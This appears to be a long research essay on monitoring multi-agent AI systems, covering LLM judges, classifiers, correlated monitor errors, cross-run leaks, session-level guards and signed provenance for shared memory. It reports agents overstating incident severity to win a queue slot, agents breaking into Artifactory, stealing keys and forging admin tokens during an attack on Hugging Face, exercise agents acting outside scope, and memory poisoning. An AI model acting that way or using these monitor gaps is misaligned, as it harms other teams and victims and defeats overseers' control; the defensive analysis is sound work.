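The one missed deadline under the judge had a different cause. The judge blocked a Sonnet 4.5 agent's crossing, but the agent also overstated the severity of its own incident, so the queue gave it the escalation slot and the other agent ran out of time. Kanchi reports five such overstatements under the defences, three with the reference monitor and two with the judge.

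A check on resource names cannot catch this. Write a proposed change as a caller, a resource, a field and a new value. If the facts warrant a 2, A's honest call and its dishonest one are

(A, A's incident, severity, 2) and (A, A's incident, severity, 4).

An ownership check reads only the first two entries, which are identical for both calls, so it must allow both or refuse both. Allowing both lets A lie, and refusing both stops A from doing its job. To tell the calls apart, a check needs the severity that the facts warrant, which neither the call nor the assignment record contains.

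The judge received the new value but had nothing to compare it with. It also seems to have decided by names alone, since it refused calls that named the other agent's incident and allowed calls that named only the caller's own. In a small separate demonstration, Kanchi constructed a redirect that would have helped the other agent, and the judge refused that as well. Using a language model as the monitor therefore does not ensure that the check takes an action's consequences into account.

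A judge that also received the original alert might notice the overstatement. Kanchi considers this kind of gap the most important open problem and suggests, for example, blocking an agent from raising an incident's severity above the warranted level when that would push another incident out of the slot. The warranted level would have to come from a source other than the agent that benefits, because a monitor that relies on unverified claims can repeat their errors. Such a check could also wrongly stop an agent whose incident really has become worse.

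How much harm gets through depends on the system. In the release pipeline, an agent could set the other back only by crossing an ownership boundary, so an ownership check covered every way of doing so. In the repaired queue, slack in the schedule usually let the other agent finish despite an overstatement. With a tighter schedule, the same overstatements would probably cause more missed deadlines.

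### Monitors in daily use

Anthropic and OpenAI run monitoring agents on real work, where the boundary is usually less clear than in Kanchi's queue. Anthropic tested the auto mode classifier on 10,000 tool calls by its employees and on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

| Version | Legitimate actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
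| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Software that tries to infer permissions from a task description has the same problem.

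The miss rate seems to rise sharply when authorized and unauthorized targets are side by side. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test of such pairs, in which auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorized actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones (20%). Some of the actions took routes that skip the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70% in the category it does check. This is a second-hand account of a test that deliberately sought out ambiguous cases, so the figures do not describe ordinary sessions. However, two agents' incidents in one queue are neighbouring targets of this kind.

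Without the classifier, the check is often a user who approves prompts out of habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers in a study for the company each encountered one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. But their refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests fatigue.

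Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

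OpenAI began by reviewing its internal coding agents after they had acted. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months the company's monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories, each a record of one agent's work. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest level of severity. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, though this is a weak test because employees can report only what they notice.

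Before the Hugging Face attack, this monitoring did not extend to every training and evaluation run that used tools. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, and for any use of Astra with tools. In the new system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The company estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that Google DeepMind has also published a plan for monitoring its internal agents, and expects the necessary measures to become increasingly costly.

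OpenAI's monitor for long-running models can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model connected to other machines under its owner's account and tried unsuccessfully to reach other employees' machines, for no good reason. The attempt did no damage, but a monitor that looks mainly for severe harm can miss an agent going beyond its assignment.

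### Ten crossings in 100,000 actions

Two of the three models in Kanchi's defence experiment crossed in more than half of their undefended episodes. In ordinary work, crossings are presumably much rarer, and when they are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents take 100,000 actions, 10 of which are crossings. A monitor detects 90% of crossings and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate actions. It then raises

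0.90 × 10 = 9 true alarms and 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. In general, if a share π of actions are crossings, the monitor detects a share *d* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of everything else, the share of alarms that are real is

*d*π / (*d*π + *f*(1 − π)).

Catching more unauthorized actions would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all of them would raise only one more true alarm. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one legitimate action in 11,000. Kanchi's judge blocked no legitimate actions, but 2,000 decisions are far too few to show that its false-alarm rate is that low. At the error rates of Anthropic's full pipeline, the same 100,000 actions would produce about 8 true alarms and 400 false ones.

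Whether these false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after each alarm. In Claude Code, the agent usually just has to retry once after a false alarm. If a person has to spend five minutes on each alarm, the 1,009 alarms in the example take 84 hours. Srikumar and Nguyen note that computer security teams already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. They recommend monitoring high-stakes agents closely and others lightly. If crossings are more common among the closely monitored agents, π is higher for that group, and a larger share of its alarms are worth reading.

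### Adding a second monitor

Adding a second monitor with the same error rates could reduce either false alarms or missed crossings. Suppose the two monitors err independently. If investigators act only when both raise an alarm, the probability of wrongly flagging a legitimate action falls to 0.01 × 0.01, which leaves 10 false alarms instead of 1,000, and both monitors still detect about 8 of the 10 crossings. If investigators act on an alarm from either monitor, they miss a crossing only 1% of the time, but the number of false alarms nearly doubles.

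Language models do not err independently, however. If two monitors each err with probability *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both err on the same case is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. The three models come from different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The table uses this correlation for both kinds of error in the example.

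| Rule for acting | Measure | One monitor | Two, independent | Two, correlation 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must raise an alarm | False alarms | 1,000 | 10 | 564 |
| Either alarm is enough | Crossings missed | 10% | 1% | 6% |

With correlated errors, the second monitor removes fewer than half of the false alarms, whereas an independent one would have removed 99%.

Other studies also find that models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a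 question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among the forecasts of three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Adding still more monitors brings quickly diminishing returns. With an average error correlation ρ, *k* monitors carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

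independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. At the measured correlation of 0.39, the nine count as 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could count as more than about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, where independence would predict 99.99%. Some questions are simply harder for everyone, but differences in difficulty explained no more than about a third of the shortfall on any of the datasets.

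A panel of judges can still outperform its best member. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked product labels for online shops, were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every single judge. Adding a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt. In Kohli's tests, by contrast, the best single judge matched or beat the panel, and 15 models voting on Colombian law reached 84.3% accuracy, against 90.5% for the best one. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of those questions, but a majority vote discards correct answers that only a minority gives. Acting on any single alarm would make use of a lone correct judge, but it would also mean acting on every other judge's false alarms.

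None of these studies tested models that watch other agents, so the correlation for crossings could be lower or higher. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge tends to accept wrong answers that it would also have given, especially when they come from a model by the same company. If A misreads its assignment as covering B's incident, a monitor built on a related model may make the same mistake.

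Choosing less similar models helps only if they are also accurate. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the same test, this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% by themselves. The mixed panel did better on a second set of examples, about safety.

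Monitors can also differ in what they read. Anthropic notes that a classifier that reads only actions can catch a model that conceals its reasoning, while a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch a model whose actions look harmless. A reference monitor relies on a lookup, so it avoids the errors that come from interpreting text. In the incident queue, it could check ownership against the assignment record and leave the judge to examine whatever the record does not settle. But both of Kanchi's defences let overstated severities through because neither had the warranted severity, and combining them would not have caught the overstatements without it.

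## What only a view across several agents can reveal

The monitoring agent in Kanchi's incident queue judges each proposed call separately, which is enough to catch a call that is wrong by itself. Other violations consist of actions that are each acceptable on their own, and a monitor can find them only by looking at several agents together or comparing several runs.

### A wrong edit, an overspent budget and a revealing time slot

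Agent A's edit to agent B's incident is visible in a single action, since the call itself names B's incident.

An overspent budget may be visible only when the records of several agents are combined. Suppose three purchasing agents share a budget of $1,000, and each may spend up to $400. If each spends $350, every agent's log shows spending within its limit, but together they have spent $1,050. A monitor that adds up the purchases would refuse the one that would exceed the budget. If two requests arrive together, the monitor must reserve the money for one before it considers the other. Otherwise it may check both against the same old total and approve both, even if the budget covers only one.

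Some violations are not visible even in a complete record of what happened. Suppose a user allows a scheduling assistant to share when she is free, but not why she is busy. Slots 10 and 11 are both free, so the assistant may offer either. If it offers slot 10 when her busy slot is an ordinary meeting, but slot 11 when it is a confidential job interview, anyone who knows this habit can infer the interview from the offer. Each offer is harmless by itself, and only a comparison of the two runs reveals that the hidden reason changed the assistant's behaviour.

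### What a monitor of single runs cannot detect

The scheduling example comes from *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which proves a limit on monitors that judge one run at a time. The paper studies compositional authorization failures, in which every action passes its own check but the run as a whole, or a pair of runs, violates what the user authorized. Its policy covers intent, purpose, provenance, consent and delegation. A monitor with enough information can check most of this policy within a single run, but not the purpose rule, which says that a disclosure may depend only on information that the task's purpose authorizes the agent to use.

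To state the rule exactly, write low(*t*) for the declared purpose and other ordinary inputs of a run *t*, and hi(*t*) for the sensitive context the agent can read. *D* picks out the part of that context the agent may use, which here is whether each slot is free. The agent's output is obs(*t*), and α picks out the parts of it that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered and any reason given. The rule requires that, for every two runs *t* and *t*′,

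if low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t*′)), then α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t*′)).

In other words, two runs that look the same to an assistant using only authorized information must lead to the same disclosure.

The theorem is that a monitor detects no violations of the purpose rule if it judges each run separately and never flags a run that complies with the rule. This matters only if at least two possible runs agree on everything authorized but differ in what they disclose, because otherwise nothing could break the rule.

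A run judged alone can be compared only with itself, and it is always consistent with itself, so it always complies. A monitor of single runs that never raises a false alarm therefore cannot flag any run, and it misses every violation. This is true whatever method the monitor uses, so a more capable model would not help.

The result depends heavily on this strict definition of a false alarm. If the assistant wrote in its reasoning that it was avoiding slot 10 because of the interview, a monitor that read this would have good reason to raise an alarm. Under the definition, however, the run would still count as compliant and the alarm as false. A monitor of single runs can therefore catch some leaks in practice, at least when the agent reveals its reason. When the monitor sees only the authorized information and the offer, a leaking assistant can look exactly like a harmless one.

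Pandey and colleagues consider a single agent, but the proof does not depend on the number of agents. A joined log of a thousand agents working on one task still records only one run, so it can reveal the overspent budget but not the scheduling leak. A log of many similar tasks could include two users who have the same free slots but different reasons for being busy, though exact matches would be rare. An auditor will usually have to create the pair by running the assistant twice and changing only the hidden reason.

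Even then, one pair may prove little, because a language model can offer slot 10 in one run and slot 11 in the next by chance. The auditor has to test over many runs whether the offers depend on the reason, and Pandey and colleagues show that no finite number of runs can make this certain for every possible agent. Preventing a leak can be simpler than detecting one. An assistant that receives only the free and busy times cannot leak the reasons, although it also cannot use them to help its user.

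### Testing judges and agents

Pandey and colleagues had nine language models judge the two scheduling runs one step at a time, in 30 trials per model. Eight models approved every step. Kimi-K2.6 blocked a step in 3 trials, but also in 1 of 30 trials without a leak. All nine reliably blocked an obvious violation, in which an agent forwarded material to an outsider. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. These paired trials all contained a leak, so they do not show how often a model would wrongly flag a harmless pair.

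In a further experiment, an agent running Qwen3-30B handled a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable on its own but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to share. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs without a guard, and in 20 of 60 with a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose. A guard that tracked the total disclosure prevented every violation and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

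Pandey and colleagues also audited Claude Sonnet 4.6, because the theorem does not show that real agents leak hidden reasons. They kept the user's free slots the same and changed only the reason she was busy. They found no leak in 80 scheduling episodes, which is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 3.7%.

Their first analysis reported a significant hidden signal that stayed stable across different random seeds. When they read the raw outputs, they found that the agent had offered identical slots in both conditions. Their software had been counting a word whose phrasing happened to differ, so they withdrew the finding. The result therefore depends heavily on α, the choice of what counts as disclosure. Including every detail of wording in α can make harmless variation look like a leak, while including only the slots could miss a leak through wording.

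### Session state held outside the agents

A monitor that links several agents' actions needs a common record of them. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps one. In its main example, an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent includes some of it in a budget report, and a sales agent emails the report to a customer. Each step is ordinary office work, and the sales agent may have no indication that the report contains payroll data.

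OpenAgentFlow intercepts each action just before it takes effect. It converts clicks, tool calls and other requests into one format that records the session, agent, action type, target, content and time. When a tool returns a sensitive value, such as a phone number from an address book, the system stores the value and its source in a memory that the agents do not control. It compares the content of later actions with the stored values. If the number appears in another agent's email, the system can apply a rule about sending contact details to outsiders. It does not treat an agent's own claim about where a value came from as trusted evidence.

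The system applies fixed rules to clear cases and uses language models to judge the rest. It can allow an action, refuse it, rewrite it or pass it on for review.

Chen and colleagues compared OpenAgentFlow with other checks on 300 constructed cases, 172 of which required a block. VeriSafe checks each action against logical rules, and Llama Guard classifies text as safe or unsafe. AgentSpec applies programmed rules, and in this test it received the earlier actions in the session as well as the current one.

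| Check | Information it received | Unsafe actions blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSafe | current action | 38% | 21% |
| Llama Guard | current action | 78% | 0% |
| Llama Guard | current action and earlier text | 53% | 0% |
| AgentSpec | ordered record of the session | 94% | 9% |
| OpenAgentFlow | session record and sources of values | 95% | 8% |

The results for OpenAgentFlow and AgentSpec differ by only two unsafe actions and one false block, so the shared history seems to matter more than OpenAgentFlow's particular design, although the checks also use different methods. More text alone is not enough, since Llama Guard did worse when it also received the earlier text. Chen and colleagues built these cases around policies that their system could enforce, so it may score lower on violations that nobody has written a rule for.

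On an outside benchmark of 1,220 proposed actions, OpenAgentFlow missed 12 of 352 unsafe actions and wrongly stopped 17 of 868 safe ones. When the same language model judged every action directly, it missed 5 but wrongly stopped 99. But this benchmark mainly tests how well a system judges an action in its context, and is a weaker test of violations spread over several agents. Chen and colleagues tested such violations more directly in three chains with 14 steps in total. OpenAgentFlow blocked the unsafe reuse of data and allowed the safe chain, but three chains are too few to estimate an error rate. On an Android emulator, where it controlled live apps, OpenAgentFlow blocked 82.5% of unsafe actions.

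Some of the misses came from sensitive values that the test cases deliberately disguised. The same problem could arise in the payroll example if the finance agent added up the salaries and reported only the total. That number would match none of the stored values, so a language model would have to recognize where it came from. Lineage labels, which follow data through such changes, could help. OpenAgentFlow also cannot check an action that reaches a resource by a route it does not intercept.

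Another limit is that OpenAgentFlow joins actions by session, which suits agents dividing up one job. But the agents that built the message board at OpenAI had separate tasks and shared only a package service. To catch them, a monitor would have to join their records by the resource they used. Joining records also requires reliable agent names, which are missing when several agents share one account.

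### Outliers and recruitment

A fixed rule can enforce a known limit, but nobody had written a rule against building a message board in a package cache. Anomaly detection looks for agents that behave unlike the others. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) represents a group of agents as a network whose links show who sends messages to whom. It converts each agent's message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then combines that list with the averages for the agent's neighbours and for the whole group. The detector is trained on normal conversations, some of them distorted with random noise to imitate an attack. It gives an agent a high anomaly score when the agent's combined result differs from everyone else's, and the software then cuts that agent's links.

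Miao and colleagues report that BlindGuard detects several kinds of planted attack without seeing examples of them first. But its anomaly score depends on the attackers being unusual. Suppose that 7 of 10 agents join an attack and send almost identical messages, while the other 3 send equally similar messages about their real work. If the similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between them, the attackers' average similarity to all 10 agents is 0.7, and the honest agents' is only 0.3. BlindGuard would rate the honest agents as the anomalies. This is realistic, because more than half of the agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack.

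A monitor might also catch an agent while another is recruiting it. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) had one agent press another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as a software password, that it had instructions never to share. Running on Qwen3-32B, the second agent revealed the secret in 66 of 152 development episodes, but it never did so when the first agent did not ask.

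Raghav trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognize the moment just before the agent gives in. With its threshold set to flag 5% of calls in harmless episodes, the probe caught 82% of the leaking calls in new Qwen3-32B episodes. A commercial text monitor without special training caught 26% at a similar alarm rate.

Most of this advantage came from training on labelled examples. A simple word-counting classifier trained on the same examples was almost as good as the probe, and it uses only the text. Raghav's secrets were exact strings, so a filter that searched messages for them would also have caught these leaks. The experiment did not test reworded or encoded secrets, where a probe could be more useful.

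The probe also flags disclosures that the agent is allowed to make, so it seems to detect a coming disclosure more than a broken rule. Stopping an agent at every alarm would be costly as well. If 5% of harmless calls trigger an alarm and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in 20 calls is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Raghav likewise found that halting on any alarm would stop most harmless episodes. A cross-agent monitor could wait until several agents trigger alarms about the same request, but then the first agents to give in would already have acted.

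### From alarm to response

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that language models sorted the company's security data and that correlating signals from different sources revealed the July 2026 break-in. According to the security vendor Miggo, the detection logic worked, but the alert's priority was too low. The disclosure does not mention a failure to page anyone, but some of its details fit Miggo's account. The attackers moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and one of the company's repairs was to make sure that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

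A slow response gives agents time to do a lot of damage. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 attacker actions between 9 and 13 July, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that most of the activity fell within a single day. If nobody reads an alert until Monday morning, most of the damage may already have happened. The agents spent the first part of those four and a half days working their way through other companies' systems, so not all of that time was a delay by Hugging Face.

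The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, responded much faster to its own incident. *Incident Report* describes a security exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models that had internet access. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The staff running the exercise began checking within minutes and found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the relevant machines.

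However, the misconduct had begun on 25 July. Over those days, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions outside the exercise, some of them aimed at real people. The hour therefore covers only the response, not the whole time the agents were active. AISI had no monitor watching the exercise itself, so the alert came from general network monitoring. A volunteer outside AISI who maintained the open-source project had refused the malicious code, which AISI's monitoring had not stopped.

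Some of these actions also connected separate runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. A monitor that combined data from the runs might have detected the same accounts in several of them, although nobody has tested this on AISI's records. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions outside an exercise while the exercise is running.

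### Who holds the logs, and what joining them costs

AISI could stop its incident quickly partly because it controlled the runs and the machines. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI had its agents' transcripts and Hugging Face had its own server logs. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack by matching those logs with records from an outside code sandbox the agents had used, according to its explanation quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It did this after the attack, too late to prevent any of it.

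Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) argue in *Deviant Machines* that describing such incidents only from the developer's side hides the role of package registries, platforms and victims. Monitoring has the same limitation, because a developer can join the logs of all its own agents and still not know what they did on somebody else's server. Companies could share alerts, but an alert is useful only if the recipient can match it to an agent. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to learn that the attackers were its own agents.

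Joining logs also creates a privacy problem, because the shared record may contain the information it is meant to protect. OpenAgentFlow has to store a phone number to recognize it in an email. An operator could instead store and compare message authentication codes of sensitive values. An ordinary hash would protect a phone number poorly, since someone could hash every possible number until one matched. Both methods would fail if an agent rewrote the value.

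Sending the joined record to an outside model exposes it further. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material. It then used an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

The amount of computation needed depends on the kind of violation. In OpenAgentFlow, 99% of the checks by fixed rules and stored values took less than half a millisecond each. On the outside benchmark, however, 41% of actions went on to a final review by a large language model. Testing for a hidden reason takes even more computation, because every comparison requires another run of the agent.

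A monitor can track a shared budget using only the agents' names, the amounts and a running total, so combining the records is easy and exposes little information. Tracking payroll data through several agents requires access to the content of their messages, which is harder to justify for routine work. Comparing whole runs is realistic mainly for occasional audits of agents that handle sensitive information, since running every task twice would roughly double the cost of the agents.

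## Signing shared state and checking it on reading

A monitor that combines the records of several agents is only as reliable as those records. If one agent can change a stored severity without leaving a trace, or write under another agent's name, the monitor will evaluate events that never happened. Authenticated provenance guards against this by having software sign each entry when an agent writes it and verify the entry before another agent reads it. The software withholds any entry that fails the check.

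### One severity record, written and read

Suppose A's incident is number 17. At 09:10, after an alarming alert, A rates it 4. By 09:40, A has learned that the alert came from a test machine and lowered the rating to 2. B's incident is rated 3, so B should get the escalation slot.

A requests the change with a tool call. The queue software confirms that the request comes from A and builds a record with six fields, each of which prevents a particular attack.

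| Field | Value | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | incident 17, severity 2 | somebody changes the rating |
| Writer | agent A | somebody credits the entry to another agent |
| Task | assignment 52 | somebody reuses a record from a different job |
| Time | 09:40 | readers cannot tell how old the rating is |
| Version | 7 | an old rating passes for the current one |
| Previous hash | digest of version 6 | somebody swaps an earlier version unnoticed |

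Next, the software turns the fields into a single string of bytes, because MACs and signatures work on bytes. This encoding must be canonical, meaning that the same record always produces the same bytes. If one program writes the severity as 2 and another as 2.0, the bytes differ and an unaltered record fails the check.

Different records must also produce different bytes. If software simply joins the incident number, the severity and the version, incident 41 with severity 3 and version 12 becomes 41312, but so does incident 4 with severity 1 and version 312. A valid tag for one record would then be valid for the other. Writing each field's length in front of it removes the ambiguity.

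With *H* for the hash function and *k* for the secret key, the encoded record and its tag are

*m*₇ = Encode(content, writer, task, time, 7, *H*(*m*₆)) and *t*₇ = MAC(*k*, *m*₇).

The software stores both. In a separate place, it notes that the latest version for incident 17 is now 7.

Before the queue assigns the slot, it reads the record back, encodes the fields again, checks the tag, and compares the version with the separate note. If someone with access to the database changes the 2 to a 4 so that A gets the slot, the tag no longer matches, and the attacker cannot compute a new one without *k*. An attacker could instead replace the whole record with a copy of version 6, which A did write and which has a valid tag, so only the version comparison detects the replacement.

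| Record in the database | Tag valid | Version is the latest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7, severity 2 | yes | yes | accept |
| Version 7, severity changed to 4 | no | yes | refuse |
| Version 6, severity 4 | yes | no | refuse |

The defence against the old record depends on where the software keeps the latest version number. If the number is in the same database as the record, the attacker can set it back too, and an administrator who restores last night's backup will do so by accident. Storing the number separately prevents this but adds a second write to every update. If the software crashes between the two writes, it may later reject a valid record.

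The check exposes hidden changes, but an attacker can still cause failures by corrupting a record, because the queue needs a severity for incident 17 even after it refuses the record. If the queue treats an unverified rating as a 1, anyone who can corrupt a single byte can delay A's incident. If it treats the rating as a 5, the same corruption gives A the slot. A safer rule is to use a verified copy from elsewhere and alert a person, although that copy may be out of date.

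### Who should hold the key

Anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one, so agents A and B should not hold the queue's key. The queue software can make and check all the MACs itself and give the agents only verified values. This is simple and fast, and works well as long as everyone trusts the queue software.

Signatures suit cases where somebody else, such as an outside investigator, needs to check the records. But the operator has to distribute public keys reliably and tell readers when one is no longer valid. Signatures also take more computation than MACs, though the difference is small compared with the computation needed to run a language model.

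Whichever method the operator chooses, the key should stay out of the model's context, because a planted instruction could cause the model to repeat it. The software around the agent should hold the key and sign on the agent's behalf. However, that software will sign whatever the model writes, so a signature shows which route an entry took but not whether the entry was justified.

It makes sense for agent A to sign its own judgments, such as "Incident 17 is a 2". But the component that carries out A's tool calls should write and sign the history of A's actions, such as "A edited incident 17 at 09:40 and nothing else", using a key that A cannot reach. If A signed that history itself, it could leave out an edit to B's incident and every signature would still verify.

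That component can link its entries in a hash chain. Entry *i* has the digest

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*i*, caller, call, result, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

Changing or deleting an entry in the middle breaks the chain, but deleting the last five entries leaves a shorter chain with no visible break. To expose such a deletion, the component has to send its newest digest to separate storage at regular intervals. If it does so every minute, an intruder who takes over the log can hide at most about a minute of past activity.

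An intruder may also steal the key. To limit the damage, the system can replace the key after each entry with its own hash, *k*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*k*ᵢ), and erase the old one. A thief who gets the current key can then forge tags for later entries but not for earlier ones, because the hash cannot feasibly be reversed. An auditor who keeps the first key offline can recompute all the later keys.

According to OpenAI, agents broke into Artifactory, the package service that hosted the message board, on 13 July 2026 and stole the key that signs its administrator tokens. They used it to forge a token, which Artifactory accepted. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, on a different internal model, found key material that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the cache and also made themselves administrators. A hardware security module, a device that signs without ever releasing its key, could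 have prevented the copying, but an intruder who controls the service might still be able to make the device sign.

In an earlier break-in, on 26 June, agents did not need the key. They sent Artifactory's token-renewal function a forged administrator token with an invalid signature. The function failed to reject it and returned a new token with a valid signature. Any component that signs data must therefore verify its input first, or it will give forgeries valid signatures.

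### SMSR and the memory of a shared assistant

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) applies signed writes to an assistant that remembers earlier conversations. When someone asks a question, the software finds the stored entries most similar to it and puts them in the model's context. Anyone who adds a false entry can therefore change the answers other people get later.

SMSR protects each entry with HMAC-SHA256, a standard MAC built on the SHA-256 hash function:

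*t* = HMAC(*K*, content ‖ session ‖ timestamp),

where ‖ means joining. The assistant can retrieve only entries whose tags are valid. Sharma's security claim is that an attacker who does not know *K* produces a valid tag with a probability of at most 2⁻²⁵⁶. That makes guessing hopeless, but theft of the key and a way of writing to memory that avoids the check are much more realistic dangers. Sharma recommends a hardware module or a dedicated store for the key, and warns that any write path around the signer defeats the scheme.

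This tag covers less than the one on the severity record, as it has no version counter or previous hash. An attacker who can write to the database could copy back an expired company policy with its original tag, and the entry would pass the check. The protected timestamp shows the policy's date, but the check does not use it to decide whether a newer policy has replaced the old one.

Sharma also argues that no fixed filter that looks only at an entry's content can guarantee protection, because an attacker can always write a relevant, fluent entry that gets through. The proof works for filters that set thresholds on properties such as similarity, but not for every possible filter, since one that refused everything would block every attack and one that knew the true policy could reject a false version. Still, the tests support the argument in practice, as false entries written like ordinary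 company policy passed a filter for keywords and odd phrasing every time.

The tests used an invented company and 15 questions about its rules, such as how large an expense must be to need approval. The table shows how often the assistant gave the attacker's answer when its memory also held ten genuine entries.

| False entries | No defence | Tag only | Tag and second component |
|---|---|---|---|
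| One, without a valid tag | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| One, with a valid tag | 93% | 100% | 38% |
| Three, with valid tags | 93% | 93% | 93% |

The zeros mainly confirm that the software works, since by design the assistant never sees an entry without a valid tag. The other two rows show that signing doesn't protect against a legitimate user who lies, because that user's entries also get valid tags.

### Drawing entries at random

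SMSR's second component is meant to defend against those dishonest users. It takes the *m* best-matching entries with valid tags, then repeats the following step five times: it draws five of those entries at random and has the model answer from them alone. A judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the assistant returns an answer with the most common label.

Suppose that *m* is 20 and one entry is false. Each draw includes the false entry with probability 5/20, or 0.25. If the attacker needs a malicious answer in at least three of the five draws, the chance of success is at most

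10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%.

Sharma measured 8.0% over 450 trials with 20 genuine entries, in line with this bound. The calculation leaves out ties. For example, if two answers are malicious, two are correct and one is neither, the malicious label might win with only two draws.

The protection weakens quickly as the attacker adds entries. With three false entries among the 20, the bound rises to 68%. Keeping the bound below 10% requires a pool of roughly 19 entries for each false one, so an operator also has to limit how much any single user can write.

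I would be more cautious about the judge than about the arithmetic.

The test scenarios specify both the correct answer and the attacker's answer, but a live assistant has no such answers to check against. A judge could discard the malicious answers if it had the true policy, but might otherwise label them correct.

The second component also makes ten model calls per question instead of one, and lowers the share of ordinary questions answered correctly from 90% to 85%. A simpler defence, A-MemGuard, compares the model's answer based on memory with its answer without memory, and let through 3.8% of attacks under the same conditions. About 17 attacks succeeded against A-MemGuard and 36 against SMSR, in 450 trials each, which suggests that A-MemGuard did better on this test, although Sharma calls the two defences comparable because their confidence intervals overlap. Unlike A-MemGuard, SMSR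 offers a worst-case bound, provided that there are few false entries.

In a more realistic test, the attacker had no access to the memory and only talked to the assistant. The assistant then wrote the false claim into its memory through the signed path, and the claim was retrieved in all 150 trials. A later user got the attacker's answer in 65.3% of trials without a defence and in 5.3% with SMSR. The second component accounted for the entire reduction, because every false entry had a genuine tag.

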